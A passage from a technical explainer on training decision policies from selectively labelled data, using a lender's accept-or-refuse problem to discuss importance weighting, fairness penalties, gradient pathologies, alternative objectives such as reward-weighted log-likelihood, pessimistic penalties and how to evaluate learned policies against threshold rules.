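2. Deploy the current policy on N applicants. Accept each at random with the probability the policy gives, and record the features and outcome of everyone accepted.
3. Take a random batch of B of these loans. For each one, draw a paper decision from the weights as they stand now. If it is an acceptance, add the loan's weighted gradient to a running total.
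4. Divide the total by the number of paper acceptances, multiply it by the learning rate and add it to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights have moved M times.
6. Deploy the new policy and start again from step 2, for T rounds in all.

During steps 3 to 5, the propensity stays fixed at the value the deployed policy used, while the probability inside the logarithm changes with every step. A lender that recomputed the propensity from the new weights would get the wrong answer.

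Dividing by paper acceptances in step 4 makes the gradient steps larger when the policy is strict but does not change their direction. If the objective includes a fairness penalty, the lender needs to divide by the number of applicants instead.

On the COMPAS data, each of the 200 rounds had 4,096 defendants and 2,560 steps with batches of 64, so the algorithm went through each round's labels at least 40 times. Reusing the same few thousand outcomes can move the policy far from the one that collected them and make it fit noise in them. In the first artificial experiment, which had 32,768 applicants, one pass could supply all 128 batches of 256. Kilbertus and colleagues found these settings through a few rounds of manual trial.

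They also started the COMPAS policies from a logistic model trained on 500 randomly sampled labelled cases. A lender with selective labels has no such sample, and would have to start from a crude exploratory policy or an existing scorecard with randomness added.

### Latest labels or all labels

Algorithm 1 uses only the labels from the latest round. Kilbertus and colleagues also ran a version that uses the labels from every round so far. The gradient estimate for each loan must then use the propensity under the policy that made the loan, and the average of the estimates from several rounds is still unbiased.

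But more data does not always reduce noise. Suppose a lender has had three rounds of 10,000 applicants and accepted those in band B with probability 0.02, then 0.05, then 0.27, making 60, 150 and 810 loans to the band. It wants to estimate the average profit per loan, whose true value is 0.04.

| Data and weights | Standard error of band B's profit per loan |
|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0.015 |
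| All rounds, estimated separately and averaged | 0.023 |
| All rounds, every loan weighted by the average propensity | 0.014 |

The separate estimates do worst because the 60 loans from the first round get a weight of 50 each, so together they count as much in the average as the 810 loans from the last. Dividing every loan by the average propensity of 0.113 treats the three rounds as one large round with a mixed policy. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a similar remedy to estimate a predictor's error on refused applicants. Its weights depend on the chance that at least one past policy would have accepted the person, so a single generous policy can keep the weights moderate. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of using recent policies that resemble the current one.

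The version that uses only the latest labels is safer if the population is changing, because old repayments may describe people who no longer apply. But once the policy has become confident about refusing band C, each new round contains almost no loans to that band, so the training data no longer includes the evidence that led to the refusal.

Rateike and colleagues criticise the method as unstable. Two runs that differ only in their random start can treat the same person very differently, and so can successive policies in one run. They propose measuring this instability by *temporal variance*, the standard deviation of a policy's utility or fairness over a stretch of rounds. If it is low, the decision-maker can stop training at any point in the stretch and deploy the current policy. Their own method first trains an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its inputs,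 on both accepted and refused applicants, so that the policy depends less on a few heavily weighted loans.

### Proposition 4: how close the policies can get

Write v(π) for the objective, which is the utility minus any fairness penalty, and v̂(π) for its value as computed by weighting labels from an exploring policy π₀. Proposition 4 states that

v(π*) = sup v̂(π)

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all exploring policies other than the optimal policy π*. The proof builds a sequence of policies that approaches the bound:

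1. No policy does better than π*, so the supremum cannot exceed v(π*).
2. Let π_n accept everyone whom π* accepts, and everyone else with probability 1/n. Every π_n is exploring.
3. The weighted utility of π_n splits into two parts. The people whom π* accepts contribute exactly the utility of π*. The others contribute a fixed finite amount divided by n.
4. As n grows, the second part disappears. The acceptance rates in the penalty converge in the same way, so v̂(π_n) approaches v(π*).

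The equality needs the weighted averages to have the right divisor, the number of applicants, which the paper's formulas do not use.

The result is a supremum and not a maximum because π* is usually not an exploring policy; here, it refuses band C with certainty. The same thing happens within the logistic class, where the infinite scores in the table correspond to n growing without limit. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that for softmax policies, which extend the logistic policy to any number of actions, the best policy is deterministic and training attains it only by sending the parameters to infinity.

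The proposition is about what the data can identify. It does not establish that gradient ascent will reach the optimum from a given start, or that a policy with a simple score can come close to it. If a single feature has two separate profitable ranges, a logistic policy can approach only the best single cut-off, however it is trained.

Utility training also does not reward exploration, because its objective counts the profit of the next policy but not the value of the labels that policy would produce. For the three-band lender with a separate score for each band, training to convergence would remove all randomness from the logistic policy, so the policy keeps exploring only because training has not finished.

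### Adding a demographic parity penalty

With the penalty of (λ/2)(b⁰ − b¹)², where b⁰ and b¹ are the shares of two groups whom the policy accepts, the gradient becomes

∇v = ∇u − λ · (b⁰ − b¹) · (∇b⁰ − ∇b¹)

If the policy accepts group 0 more often, the extra term lowers the scores of group 0 and raises those of group 1, in proportion to the gap in acceptance rates.

The penalty acts like a change in the cost of accepting an applicant. Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, the policy accepts 60% of men and 50% of women, and λ = 0.2. The penalty adds λ × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04 to the cost of accepting a man and subtracts 0.04 from the cost of accepting a woman, so the effective cost is 0.74 for men and 0.66 for women. Accepting men in band B, who repay 74% of the time, would then bring no net gain or loss. As the gap closes, both costs move back towards 0.7. If only 20% of applicants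 were women, their cost would fall to 0.60 and the men's would rise to just 0.725, because it takes fewer loans to move a small group's acceptance rate by one point. Gradient ascent thus arrives at the separate thresholds that Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived.

Policies are often not allowed to use group membership. In the experiments of Kilbertus and colleagues, group membership is used only in the penalty, and the policy's inputs are the other features. The penalty therefore changes the cost of a decision according to a person's record, not their group. A woman whose record is typical of male applicants would face a higher cost, although the penalty is meant to help women.

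Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, as Valdrighi and colleagues note, so the lender can calculate the penalty from all its applicants without weights. Other fairness criteria, such as equality of opportunity, do depend on outcomes. Equality of opportunity requires a policy to accept the same share of each group's good payers. A lender that measured this on its borrowers alone would always find a gap of zero, because it accepted all of them.

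The penalty's gradient is a product of two averages, so the lender cannot compute it one loan at a time. Estimating both averages from the same small batch also penalises gaps that are only chance, which the lender can avoid by estimating them from all recent applicants. A large penalty also requires a lower learning rate. Kilbertus and colleagues tried values of λ from about 0.3 to 10,000 in their artificial experiments. With two equal groups and λ = 10,000, a gap of one percentage point shifts the cost by 200, whereas a repaid loan is worth 1, so a learning rate that suits plain utility would badly overshoot.

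### Noise from rarely accepted applicants

Kilbertus and colleagues name two drawbacks of their method. It may need a lot of data from an initial policy that loses money, and its gradient is noisy when the new policy often accepts people whom the old one rarely accepted.

Without the paper draw, a loan moves the model's weights by the borrower's features times (y − c) · σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)) / π₀. Suppose the old policy gave an applicant a score of −5, which means a propensity of 0.0067. At the first step the new policy is the same as the old one, and the multiplier is +0.30 for a repayment or −0.70 for a default. If training then raises the score to 0, the multiplier for the same loan becomes +11 or −26. These large updates occur because the new policy has moved far from the old one, so the simplest protection is to stop training early and redeploy. Engineers can also clip the importance weights,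 σ(s) / π₀, but this introduces bias.

Another common remedy is to subtract a constant β, called a baseline, from every reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that any β leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own decisions. Those decisions include refusals, so a lender that subtracts β only from the profits on its loans in effect raises the cost from c to c + β and will train a stricter policy.

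*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) gives a formula for the constant β that, when subtracted from the reward, minimises the variance of the gradient. This constant is an average of the rewards, with more weight on decisions whose probability is sensitive to the parameters. For the three-band lender learning from its own current policy, the best β is −0.017, which reduces the variance by about 0.3%. The reduction is small because refusals earn zero and the uncertain loans earn close to zero, so there is little to subtract. A baseline helps more in recommender systems, where every action earns something.

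### Gradients that vanish

The average gradient for a band contains the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)). This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.20 at −1, 0.0066 at −5 and 0.00005 at −10. A policy that chooses one action with near certainty therefore learns very slowly, even if that action is wrong.

Suppose band B has its own score and the lender knows the gradient exactly. With small steps, raising the score to 0 takes about 36 times as many steps from −5 as from −1, and about 5,000 times as many from −10. If the lender's first batch happened to contain several band B defaults, the updates could push the score so low that it would take years to recover. A band that the policy wrongly accepts almost every time is also slow to correct, because the factor is just as small even though labels are plentiful.

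When a band has its own score, the average gradient at least points the right way if there are only two decisions, but it may not if there are three or more. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study policies that almost always take one inferior action. Actions with even lower rewards pull down the policy's average, so the inferior action's reward is above average and its score keeps rising. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst and 1% on the best. Ordinary gradient ascent moved towards a policy that nearly always took an inferior action and needed more than 7,000 steps to escape. A lender's policy for choosing between full loans, small loans and refusals could get stuck in the same way.

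Their remedy multiplies each action's term by a number between 0 and 1. The number depends on the product of the action's *advantage* (its reward minus the policy's average) and its *surprisal* (minus the logarithm of its probability). Rare bad actions then contribute almost nothing. In the limiting case, where every action with a negative advantage drops out, Mei and Osband prove that the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the inferior action's probability and the best one's, whereas ordinary gradient ascent can take exponentially long.

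This remedy does not help a lender that only accepts or refuses, because the bound also contains one over the combined probability of all actions other than the inferior one. With two decisions, that probability is the small chance of acceptance, so the time still grows as the chance shrinks. A direct calculation for this case gives almost the same speed with and without the remedy. Mei and Osband also constructed a case with shared parameters in which their method settles on a suboptimal policy. However, when a neural network had to choose the right label for handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary method.

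Other remedies keep the policy from becoming deterministic. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. An entropy bonus works similarly by rewarding randomness. Mei and Osband note that it speeds up training but biases the optimum, and the bias is easy to calculate here. With a bonus of τ times the entropy, the best probability of accepting a band is σ((p − c)/τ). At τ = 0.05, this is 99% for band A, 69% for band B and 0.25% for band C. Utility falls from 0.137 to 0.132, mostly because the policy refuses 31% of band B, but this randomness also lets the policy keep changing during training. Even with the bonus, the policy accepts band C too rarely to explore it much.

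A lender could also rescale the step with the *natural* policy gradient, which divides the gradient by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. For a band with its own score, this cancels the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), so the average step is proportional to p − c however close the acceptance probability is to 0 or 1. But rescaling also increases the noise. At a score of −5 the lender makes about 20 loans to the 3,000 band B applicants in a round, and 20 outcomes are too few to detect a four-point difference, however the step is rescaled. The gradient is slow partly because of the method and partly because there are so few labels. Setting a minimum acceptance probability addresses both problems.

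### The semi-logistic policy's missing gradients

The semi-logistic policy accepts everyone with a score of 0 or more, and accepts everyone else with the logistic probability. For scores below 0, its gradient is the same as the logistic policy's. For all other scores the gradient is zero, because a small change in the score leaves the acceptance probability at 1.

Applicants who are certain to be accepted therefore have no effect on training. If band C has its own score, starting at +0.5, the lender accepts the whole band and loses 0.060 per applicant, but the defaults never lower the score, as they would under the logistic policy. When bands share weights, only loans to applicants with negative scores can correct the mistake, and those loans may make it worse. For example, if the lender raises the constant because band B is doing well, band C's score rises too.

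The second fault is at the cut-off, where the chance of acceptance jumps from one half to 1. When the weights change, some applicants cross the cut-off, and their chance of acceptance changes by one half. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the published estimator as unbiased, but it leaves out this effect, which is part of the true gradient.

The log-derivative trick assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a simple case where it fails. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, its average is θ/2, so the gradient of the average with respect to θ is 1/2. The trick gives a gradient of −1/2 because it does not account for the change in the upper limit of the range.

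The jump matters even though almost nobody has a score of exactly 0. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) show why in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, which studies a different way of estimating gradients, for fitting probability models that contain jumps. They prove that the true gradient has an extra term for the jumps, which can be large even though a random draw lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives a simpler example. The objective is the expected value of a reward minus θ²/2, where the reward is 1 if θ plus a standard normal random number is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. An estimator that ignores the jump stops at θ = 0, but the true optimum is at about 0.37.

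A simple case shows the effect on a lender. Suppose applicants' repayment rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the lender knows each applicant's rate p, and the score is 10 × (p − t), so only the cut-off t is left to learn. The best cut-off for a semi-logistic policy is about 0.77. This is a little above the cost of 0.7 because a higher cut-off reduces the losses on exploratory loans to applicants below it. Even with unlimited data, the published gradient is zero at about 0.84, so the lender would stop there and earn 6% less than it would at 0.77. The error shrinks as the score becomes steeper, so it matters most early in training, when the policy is still exploring widely.

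Doubling the chance of acceptance below the cut-off, from σ(s) to 2σ(s), removes the jump, because the chance reaches 1 at a score of 0. The estimator then omits nothing. However, the lender explores twice as much, and people accepted with certainty still contribute no gradient.

The lender can fix both faults by using one policy for training and another for deployment. It deploys the semi-logistic policy and records the propensities, which are 1 above the cut-off and σ(s) below it. It then trains a plain logistic policy on those loans. The weights are correct because they depend only on how the lender made the loans, and every borrower now affects the training, including those accepted with probability 1. When training ends, the lender accepts everyone whose new score is at least 0 and explores below that. This policy differs from the one that training optimised, so the lender should estimate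 its utility separately before using it.

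## Other training objectives that use the same data

Gradient ascent on estimated utility is slow when the policy gives a good decision a very low probability, because the gradient is multiplied by that probability. The lender can avoid this by training on the same loans with a different objective. Some of these objectives estimate a policy's utility very badly, or not at all, but can still produce better policies.

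### Why many actions make utility training harder

Aouali and Sakhi studied policies that choose among thousands or millions of actions, such as a service that recommends one film from its catalogue. A softmax policy gives every action a score and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(score). Their results apply to any utility estimate that is linear in these probabilities, including inverse propensity weighting, its clipped version and the doubly robust estimator.

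Suppose exactly one film in a catalogue of K earns a click, and the policy starts by recommending every film equally often. The expected reward is the probability π of recommending that film, which starts at 1/K. The gradient for its score is π(1 − π), which is also small when K is large. The proof shows that each step of gradient ascent, with a step size of at most 1, lowers 1/π by at most 4.5. With a million films, 1/π must fall from a million to 10 before the policy recommends the right film 10% of the time, which takes at least 222,000 steps even with the exact gradient.

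Aouali and Sakhi also adapt a 2019 result to show that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A local maximum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. A lender with two decisions and a separate score for each band does not have this problem. But if bands share weights, the lender's utility is a weighted sum of rising and falling S-shaped curves, which can have several peaks.

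Both results show that bad cases exist, but not that they are typical. The plateau result also covers only plain gradient ascent, while engineers often use optimisers that rescale the steps. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the problem matters in practice.

### Reward-weighted log-likelihood

The alternative that Aouali and Sakhi favour replaces the new policy's probability with its logarithm. For n records, each with an action a and a reward r, it maximises

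(1/n) · Σ g · log π(a | x), with g = r / max(π₀(a | x), τ)

where τ is the floor on the propensity, as in clipped weighting. This is a log-likelihood in which records with a high reward count for more. Other versions drop the propensity or use an exponential of the reward as the weight.

The objective is concave if each score is a linear function of the weights, which means that it has no local maxima apart from the global one:

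1. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the action's score minus log Σ e^(score).
2. The score is linear in the weights.
3. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so subtracting it gives a concave function.
4. Multiplying concave functions by weights g that are zero or positive, and adding them up, keeps the result concave.

The plateau also disappears, because a recorded click on a film gives that film's score a gradient of g(1 − π) instead of g · π(1 − π). If the policy recommends the film one time in a million, the gradient is a million times larger.

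However, the objective has a different optimum. Without clipping, a flexible policy learns to choose each action in proportion to its average reward. If three actions have average rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it chooses them 50%, 39% and 11% of the time and averages 0.74, compared with 0.9 for always choosing the best. The service should therefore always choose the action with the highest learned probability. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, this gives the same decisions as maximising the clipped estimate of utility.

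A smooth objective can still lead to a bad policy. Aouali and Sakhi illustrate the two objectives with these three rewards, 60 records, and an old policy that took the worst action 99.5% of the time. The utility estimate has flat regions separated by a steep strip, while the log-likelihood rises smoothly to one peak. But 74% of such datasets would contain neither of the better actions, and the log-likelihood would then peak at the worst action.

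The lender cannot use the formula directly, because a default earns −0.7 and a negative weight breaks the fourth step. It can instead treat a default as a reward of 0.7 for refusing, which changes the utility only by a constant. Each repaid loan then adds 0.3 · log σ(s) to the objective and each default adds 0.7 · log(1 − σ(s)), both divided by the propensity. With a separate score for each band, training ends at acceptance probabilities of 89%, 55% and 22% for bands A, B and C. The probability is above one half exactly when the repayment rate is above 70%, so the best rule is to accept everybody above one half. This objective is a weighted logistic regression, so the lender is again fitting a predictor.

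### Films, streams and books

Aouali and Sakhi compared the objectives on three recommendation datasets: MovieLens with 60,000 films, Twitch with 200,000 streams and GoodReads with a million books. They gave the policy half of each user's history and hid the other half. A simulated old policy recommended one of the 100 items that looked most suitable, and the reward was 1 if the item was in the hidden half. This produced about 133,000 records for MovieLens and 400,000 for each of the other two.

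They then trained every method with several batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. The utility estimates were so sensitive to these settings that small changes could make performance collapse. The log-likelihood objectives gave consistently high rewards and the best policies on all three datasets. Across five random seeds, the rewards of the log-likelihood methods also varied about a tenth as much.

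Accuracy in estimating utility did not predict which method would learn the best policy. The log-likelihood objectives estimated a policy's value with errors too large to fit on the chart. OffCEM and POTEC have the same optimum with unlimited data, but POTEC did consistently better because it first chooses among 2,000 clusters of items and then uses a reward model to choose within the cluster.

Part of the difficulty came from letting the policy recommend items without data. Restricting it to the old policy's 100 items for each user made inverse propensity weighting far more stable and also improved the log-likelihood method. The log-likelihood method's advantage also shrank with fewer actions. With 100 or 500 films, clipped weighting learned faster at first, and the log-likelihood method was ahead only by the end of ten passes through the data. The experiments are therefore weak evidence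 about which method suits a lender with only two possible decisions. They also did not include the direct method, which predicts the reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) tested that method on small language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In use, the only feedback would be whether the chosen option was right. For example, a customer might reopen a ticket that the model had sent to the wrong team.

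Yuan simulated this with Banking77, a set of messages from bank customers that people have labelled by topic:

1. For each of 9,942 messages, the model saw ten options: the right topic, eight wrong ones, and "other", which was always wrong.
2. It chose an option at random, using its own probabilities 90% of the time and equal probabilities 10% of the time. Every option therefore had some chance of selection.
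3. The log recorded the choice, its propensity and whether it was right. The model's sampled choices were right 73.9% of the time, and its favourite option was right 83.6% of the time.
4. Yuan trained new versions on the first 500, 2,000 or 5,000 records and tested them on 3,080 other messages.

The training loss is the squared difference between the probability p of the chosen option and the outcome, which is 1 if the option was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training therefore raises p after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one. Yuan calls this Chosen-Action Proper Scoring. It is the direct method, with the language model as the predictor.

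The usual alternative is to fine-tune on only the correct answers. The table shows accuracy after 5,000 records on Banking77 and on a second dataset, where the model must name the emotion in a message.

| Training | Banking77 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Right answers only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Chosen option's probability | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| Correct labels for every message | 94.6% | 87.1% |

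Training on the chosen option's probability scored 2.6 points higher on Banking77 than training on right answers only. The gain was much larger on the emotion data, where more than half of the recorded answers were wrong and training on right answers only discarded them. The model trained on right answers only was also overconfident. When it was at least 95% confident in an answer on Banking77, it was wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the model trained on the chosen option's probability. The second model reached that confidence on 74% of messages, compared with 92% for the first.

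In one test, weighting the squared error by inverse propensity changed accuracy by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. In theory, the weights make no difference for a flexible enough model, because the expected squared error is smallest at the true probability no matter how often the old policy chose the option. They matter only when the model can't fit every option and has to trade an error on one against an error on another.

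The evidence is limited because Yuan derived the feedback from existing labels and used only two datasets, with one old policy for each. The method that used only right answers was trained only once per dataset, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the gain. Yuan also did not test the doubly robust method or a policy trained directly on weighted utility, so the result about weights applies only to weighted versions of a prediction loss.

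Lending also differs in that two identical applicants can have different outcomes, whereas a customer's message has one right topic. When Yuan flipped 30% of the recorded outcomes to examine noise, a model trained to the end memorised the errors and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below that of the untrained model. Stopping training when the model best predicted held-out outcomes prevented this.

### A reward that favours wrong answers

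Squared error works as a loss but can fail badly as a reward. In one run with full labels, Yuan used 1 − (outcome − p)² as the reward for REINFORCE, the sampling method that Kilbertus and colleagues use. On questions that ask for a rating on a scale, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, which is worse than guessing. On questions about a message's topic, it fell only from 95.6% to 94.8%.

Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and two wrong options 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are:

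- 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84 for choosing the right option
- 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for choosing the first wrong option
- 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 for choosing the second wrong option

Giving a wrong option a low probability is an accurate forecast, so the least likely wrong option gets the highest reward. REINFORCE makes options with above-average rewards more likely. The average here is 0.876 and the right option's reward is below it, so training lowers the probability of the right option. With only two options, the rewards are always equal and the model learns nothing.

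This happens because the reward depends on p, but REINFORCE treats the reward as a fixed number, so it changes only how often the model chooses each option. Using the squared error as a loss adjusts p directly. REINFORCE also worked when the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lender's reward, y − c, does not depend on the policy's probabilities either, so the lender does not have this problem.

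### When fitting the outcomes is enough

These experiments suggest that a lender with exploration in its data and a flexible model may gain little from training on utility. In Yuan's runs with full labels, REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, which maximises accuracy directly, and the approach that fits the chosen option's probability both reached about 62% on the rating questions. Yuan also cites a 2021 comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on more than 500 datasets, in which a learner that fitted the observed rewards without weights and then took the action with the highest predicted reward was competitive.

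The flexible model is essential. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that predict rewards with a linear model on a problem that no linear model can fit. Each case is a random point in a disk of radius 1. A safe action always gives a reward of 1.2. Four others give 1 within a radius of 0.95, but outside it one of them gives 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. The best policy averages about 6.0 because nearly 10% of the points lie in the outer ring. The linear methods can settle on the safe action, and a method that learned a policy directly did substantially better. A more flexible reward model might have closed the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

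When there are many actions, a predictor also needs a way to learn about those that rarely appear in the data. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) assumes that the actions' parameters share a hidden structure, so data on one film also helps the method learn about similar films. If that assumption holds, the method's average loss shrinks like 1/√n, even if the old policy didn't try every action. Its advantage over standard direct methods grew with the number of actions.

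### Pessimism when some decisions are rare

A policy that maximises an estimate will tend to exploit the estimate's errors. Suppose the old policy always accepted band A, accepted band B with probability 0.2 and accepted band C with probability 0.002. Among 10,000 applicants, it made four loans to band C, each with a weight of 500. If at least three of the four borrowers repay, which happens 18% of the time, band C looks profitable. The lender then accepts the band and loses 0.060 per applicant.

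Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, proposed subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated utility before comparing policies. The main part of the penalty is a multiplier β times

(1/n) · √( Σ 1 / propensity of the decision that the policy would make )

where the sum runs over all applicants. The table applies it with β = 1 when all four borrowers in band C happen to repay.

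| Bands accepted | Estimated utility | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| A and B | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.122 |
| A, B and C | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.096 |

The lender now chooses the right rule. The penalty uses the propensities because the observed spread of outcomes would be zero for four repaid loans and so would not indicate any risk.

The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the penalty is large enough that every policy's estimate is within its own penalty of the truth.

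1. The chosen policy earns at least its estimate minus its penalty.
2. The lender chose it because this figure was the highest, so it is at least as high as the figure for the best policy.
3. The best policy's estimate is at most one penalty below its true utility, so its figure is at most two penalties below.

The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best policy. This bound holds however poorly the data cover bad policies, whereas the usual guarantee for maximising the plain estimate depends on the worst-covered policy. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their method requires known propensities, and they optimise its objective approximately because it is not concave.

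β is hard to choose. In the example, any value above 2.7 makes the lender refuse band B. The theorem's formula gives about 87, and at that value the lender would need more than 10 million applicants before it accepted the band. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing β by cross-validation instead. They report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets.

Pessimism also hinders learning, because a band that the old policy rarely accepted gets a large penalty and the new policy may refuse it again. Girard and colleagues nevertheless use a pessimistic rule after every decision and prove that the total loss can grow very slowly. They don't require a minimum probability for every action, but they assume that a policy which earns nearly as much as the best one also makes similar decisions. A lender that almost never accepts band B breaks this assumption, because it earns only 0.012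 less than the best policy while making different decisions, so it still needs to explore.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to lenders that care about risk as well as average profit. When there are very many actions, pessimistic objectives still have plateaus and local maxima. Aouali and Sakhi tried several at different strengths, and none beat the clipped reward-weighted log-likelihood. Some of the penalties pull the weights towards the old policy, which makes training easy only when the penalty is so strong that the policy hardly changes.

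### Choosing an objective

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions, all of them well covered, and a flexible model that fits | Fit a predictor to the observed outcomes and take the best-rated action | A variable that drove the old decisions is missing |
| Few actions, all of them well covered, but the model must stay simple | Train on weighted utility, starting from a weighted logistic regression | Noise and local maxima |
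| Thousands of actions or more, with rewards of zero or above | Reward-weighted log-likelihood, restricted to actions that the old policy could take | The best action may not be among them |
| Some actions rarely tried, and no chance to collect more data | A pessimistic penalty, with recorded propensities | Refusing good cases that the old policy seldom accepted |
| Some actions never tried | Exploration, or a model that links them to other actions | Nothing in the data can check the link |

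When more than one row applies, coverage should come first, because a better model or an easier objective can't supply outcomes for a band where no applicants were accepted. When coverage is good and predicted repayment matches actual repayment near the cut-off, the predictor already gives the right decisions, so utility training can improve little.

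## Testing whether the learned policy earns more than the predictor

A lender that has trained a policy to maximise utility still needs to know whether the policy earns more than the threshold rule it would replace. The lender can't tell from the training objective, because it calculated that objective on the same loans it used to train the policy. The lender has to train both rules under fair conditions and compare them on applicants whose data was not used in training.

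### What to measure

Kilbertus and colleagues tracked two measures of utility. One is test utility, the average profit per case if the decision-maker applied the current policy to a held-out sample of the whole population. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation or on a fully labelled dataset, but a working lender has to estimate it by weighting its loans.

Effective utility is the average profit that the decision-maker made while learning:

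û(t) = (1/(N·t)) · Σ (y − c)

Here N is the number of cases per round, t is the number of rounds so far, and the sum runs over everyone accepted in those rounds. A lender can calculate this quantity from its own accounts, because refusals earn zero.

Suppose the three-band lender sees 10,000 applicants a round. In the first round it accepts band A and 20% of everybody else, and from then on it accepts bands A and B. Its test utility rises to 0.137 after the first round. Its effective utility is 0.115 after one round, 0.126 after two and 0.135 after ten, compared with a constant 0.125 for a lender that always accepts only band A. Reporting only test utility would omit the utility lost by exploring, and stopping the experiment after the first round would show little besides that loss.

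The fairness measure is the gap between two groups' acceptance rates on the held-out cases. Rateike and colleagues also measured how often the decision about a simulated person would change if their gender were different. A policy trained with a penalty on the acceptance gap got worse on this second measure over time, so penalising one kind of unfairness does not guarantee a reduction in another.

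They calculate temporal variance, their measure of stability, as

√( (1/(t₂ − t₁)) · Σ (M(π_t) − μ)² )

M is the utility or the acceptance gap of the policy in round t, and μ is its average over rounds t₁ to t₂. The formula can miss changes in individual decisions. If a policy accepted one half of band B in one round and the other half in the next, its utility would stay the same and its temporal variance would be zero, although every applicant in the band would get a different decision. The share of held-out people whose decision changes between rounds, or between runs with different random starts, is therefore also worth reporting.

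Averages over runs can hide failures too. If a lender makes only 100 trial loans to band B, it has about a 15% chance of wrongly abandoning the band. The median utility over many such runs is 0.137, the same as if the lender never made this mistake, while the mean is 0.135. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile would also hide the failures.

### The experiments of 2020

Kilbertus and colleagues compared four decision methods over 200 rounds. The first was the optimal rule, which the researchers could calculate only in the artificial settings. The second fitted a logistic predictor by maximum likelihood and applied a threshold. The other two were the logistic and semi-logistic policies, trained for utility. All four methods received the same cases in each round, but each received outcomes only for the cases it accepted, so they had different amounts of data. The reported results are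 medians of 30 runs.

| | One cut-off | Two profitable ranges | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost c | 0.142 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Cases per round | 32,768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Gradient steps per round | 128 | 32 | 2,560 |
| Loans or releases per step | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.5, reduced by 20% every 30 rounds | 0.1 |

In the first artificial setting, the exploring policies found the best cut-off, −0.3, but the threshold rule missed it. The threshold rule also produced a wider gap between the two groups' acceptance rates than the optimal policy did. The groups' scores followed bell curves centred on 0.5 and −0.5, truncated at −0.8 and 0.8, so the best cut-off accepts about 78% of one group and 62% of the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. A rule that kept its cut-off at 0 would accept about 59% and 41%, a gap of 19 points.

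With a cost of 0.142, accepting a bad case loses 0.142 and refusing a good one forgoes 0.858, so exploring through random acceptances loses little, while excessive caution loses a lot. For the three-band lender, with a cost of 0.7, accepting a bad case loses more than refusing a good one.

In the second setting, the exploring policies found the best single threshold, which is the most a logistic policy can achieve there. Higher utility came with a larger acceptance gap in this setting. A strong enough fairness penalty closed the gap in both settings but, as expected, lowered utility.

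For COMPAS, Kilbertus and colleagues trained on 80% of the records and held out 20%. The exploring policies led in effective utility after round 100, so by then they had made up for their early losses. But 100 rounds of 4,096 cases are about 410,000 decisions, which would take a lender with 4,096 applicants a month more than eight years.

The experiment also reused the same people, because each round drew its cases from the training records with replacement. The version of COMPAS that Rateike and colleagues used has 5,278 people. If this experiment's earlier version was about the same size, the 200 rounds included 819,200 decisions about roughly 4,200 people, or nearly 200 each. If an exploring policy released a person with probability 0.1 each time, that person would almost certainly be released at least once in that many draws. No court gets so many chances to learn about the same defendant,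 so the experiment is weak evidence of how many new cases exploration needs to be worthwhile.

Kilbertus and colleagues say that the dataset likely suffered from selective labels. A judge's earlier decisions affected whose behaviour could enter the records, and the experiment treats those records as the whole population. They also describe y as rearrest and the positive decision as release. If taken literally, their formula would then reward a court for releasing people whom the police later arrested, though this may be only a slip in the description. Rateike and colleagues state that they reversed the label so that y = 1 means no rearrest.

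### Steadying the policy with unlabelled cases

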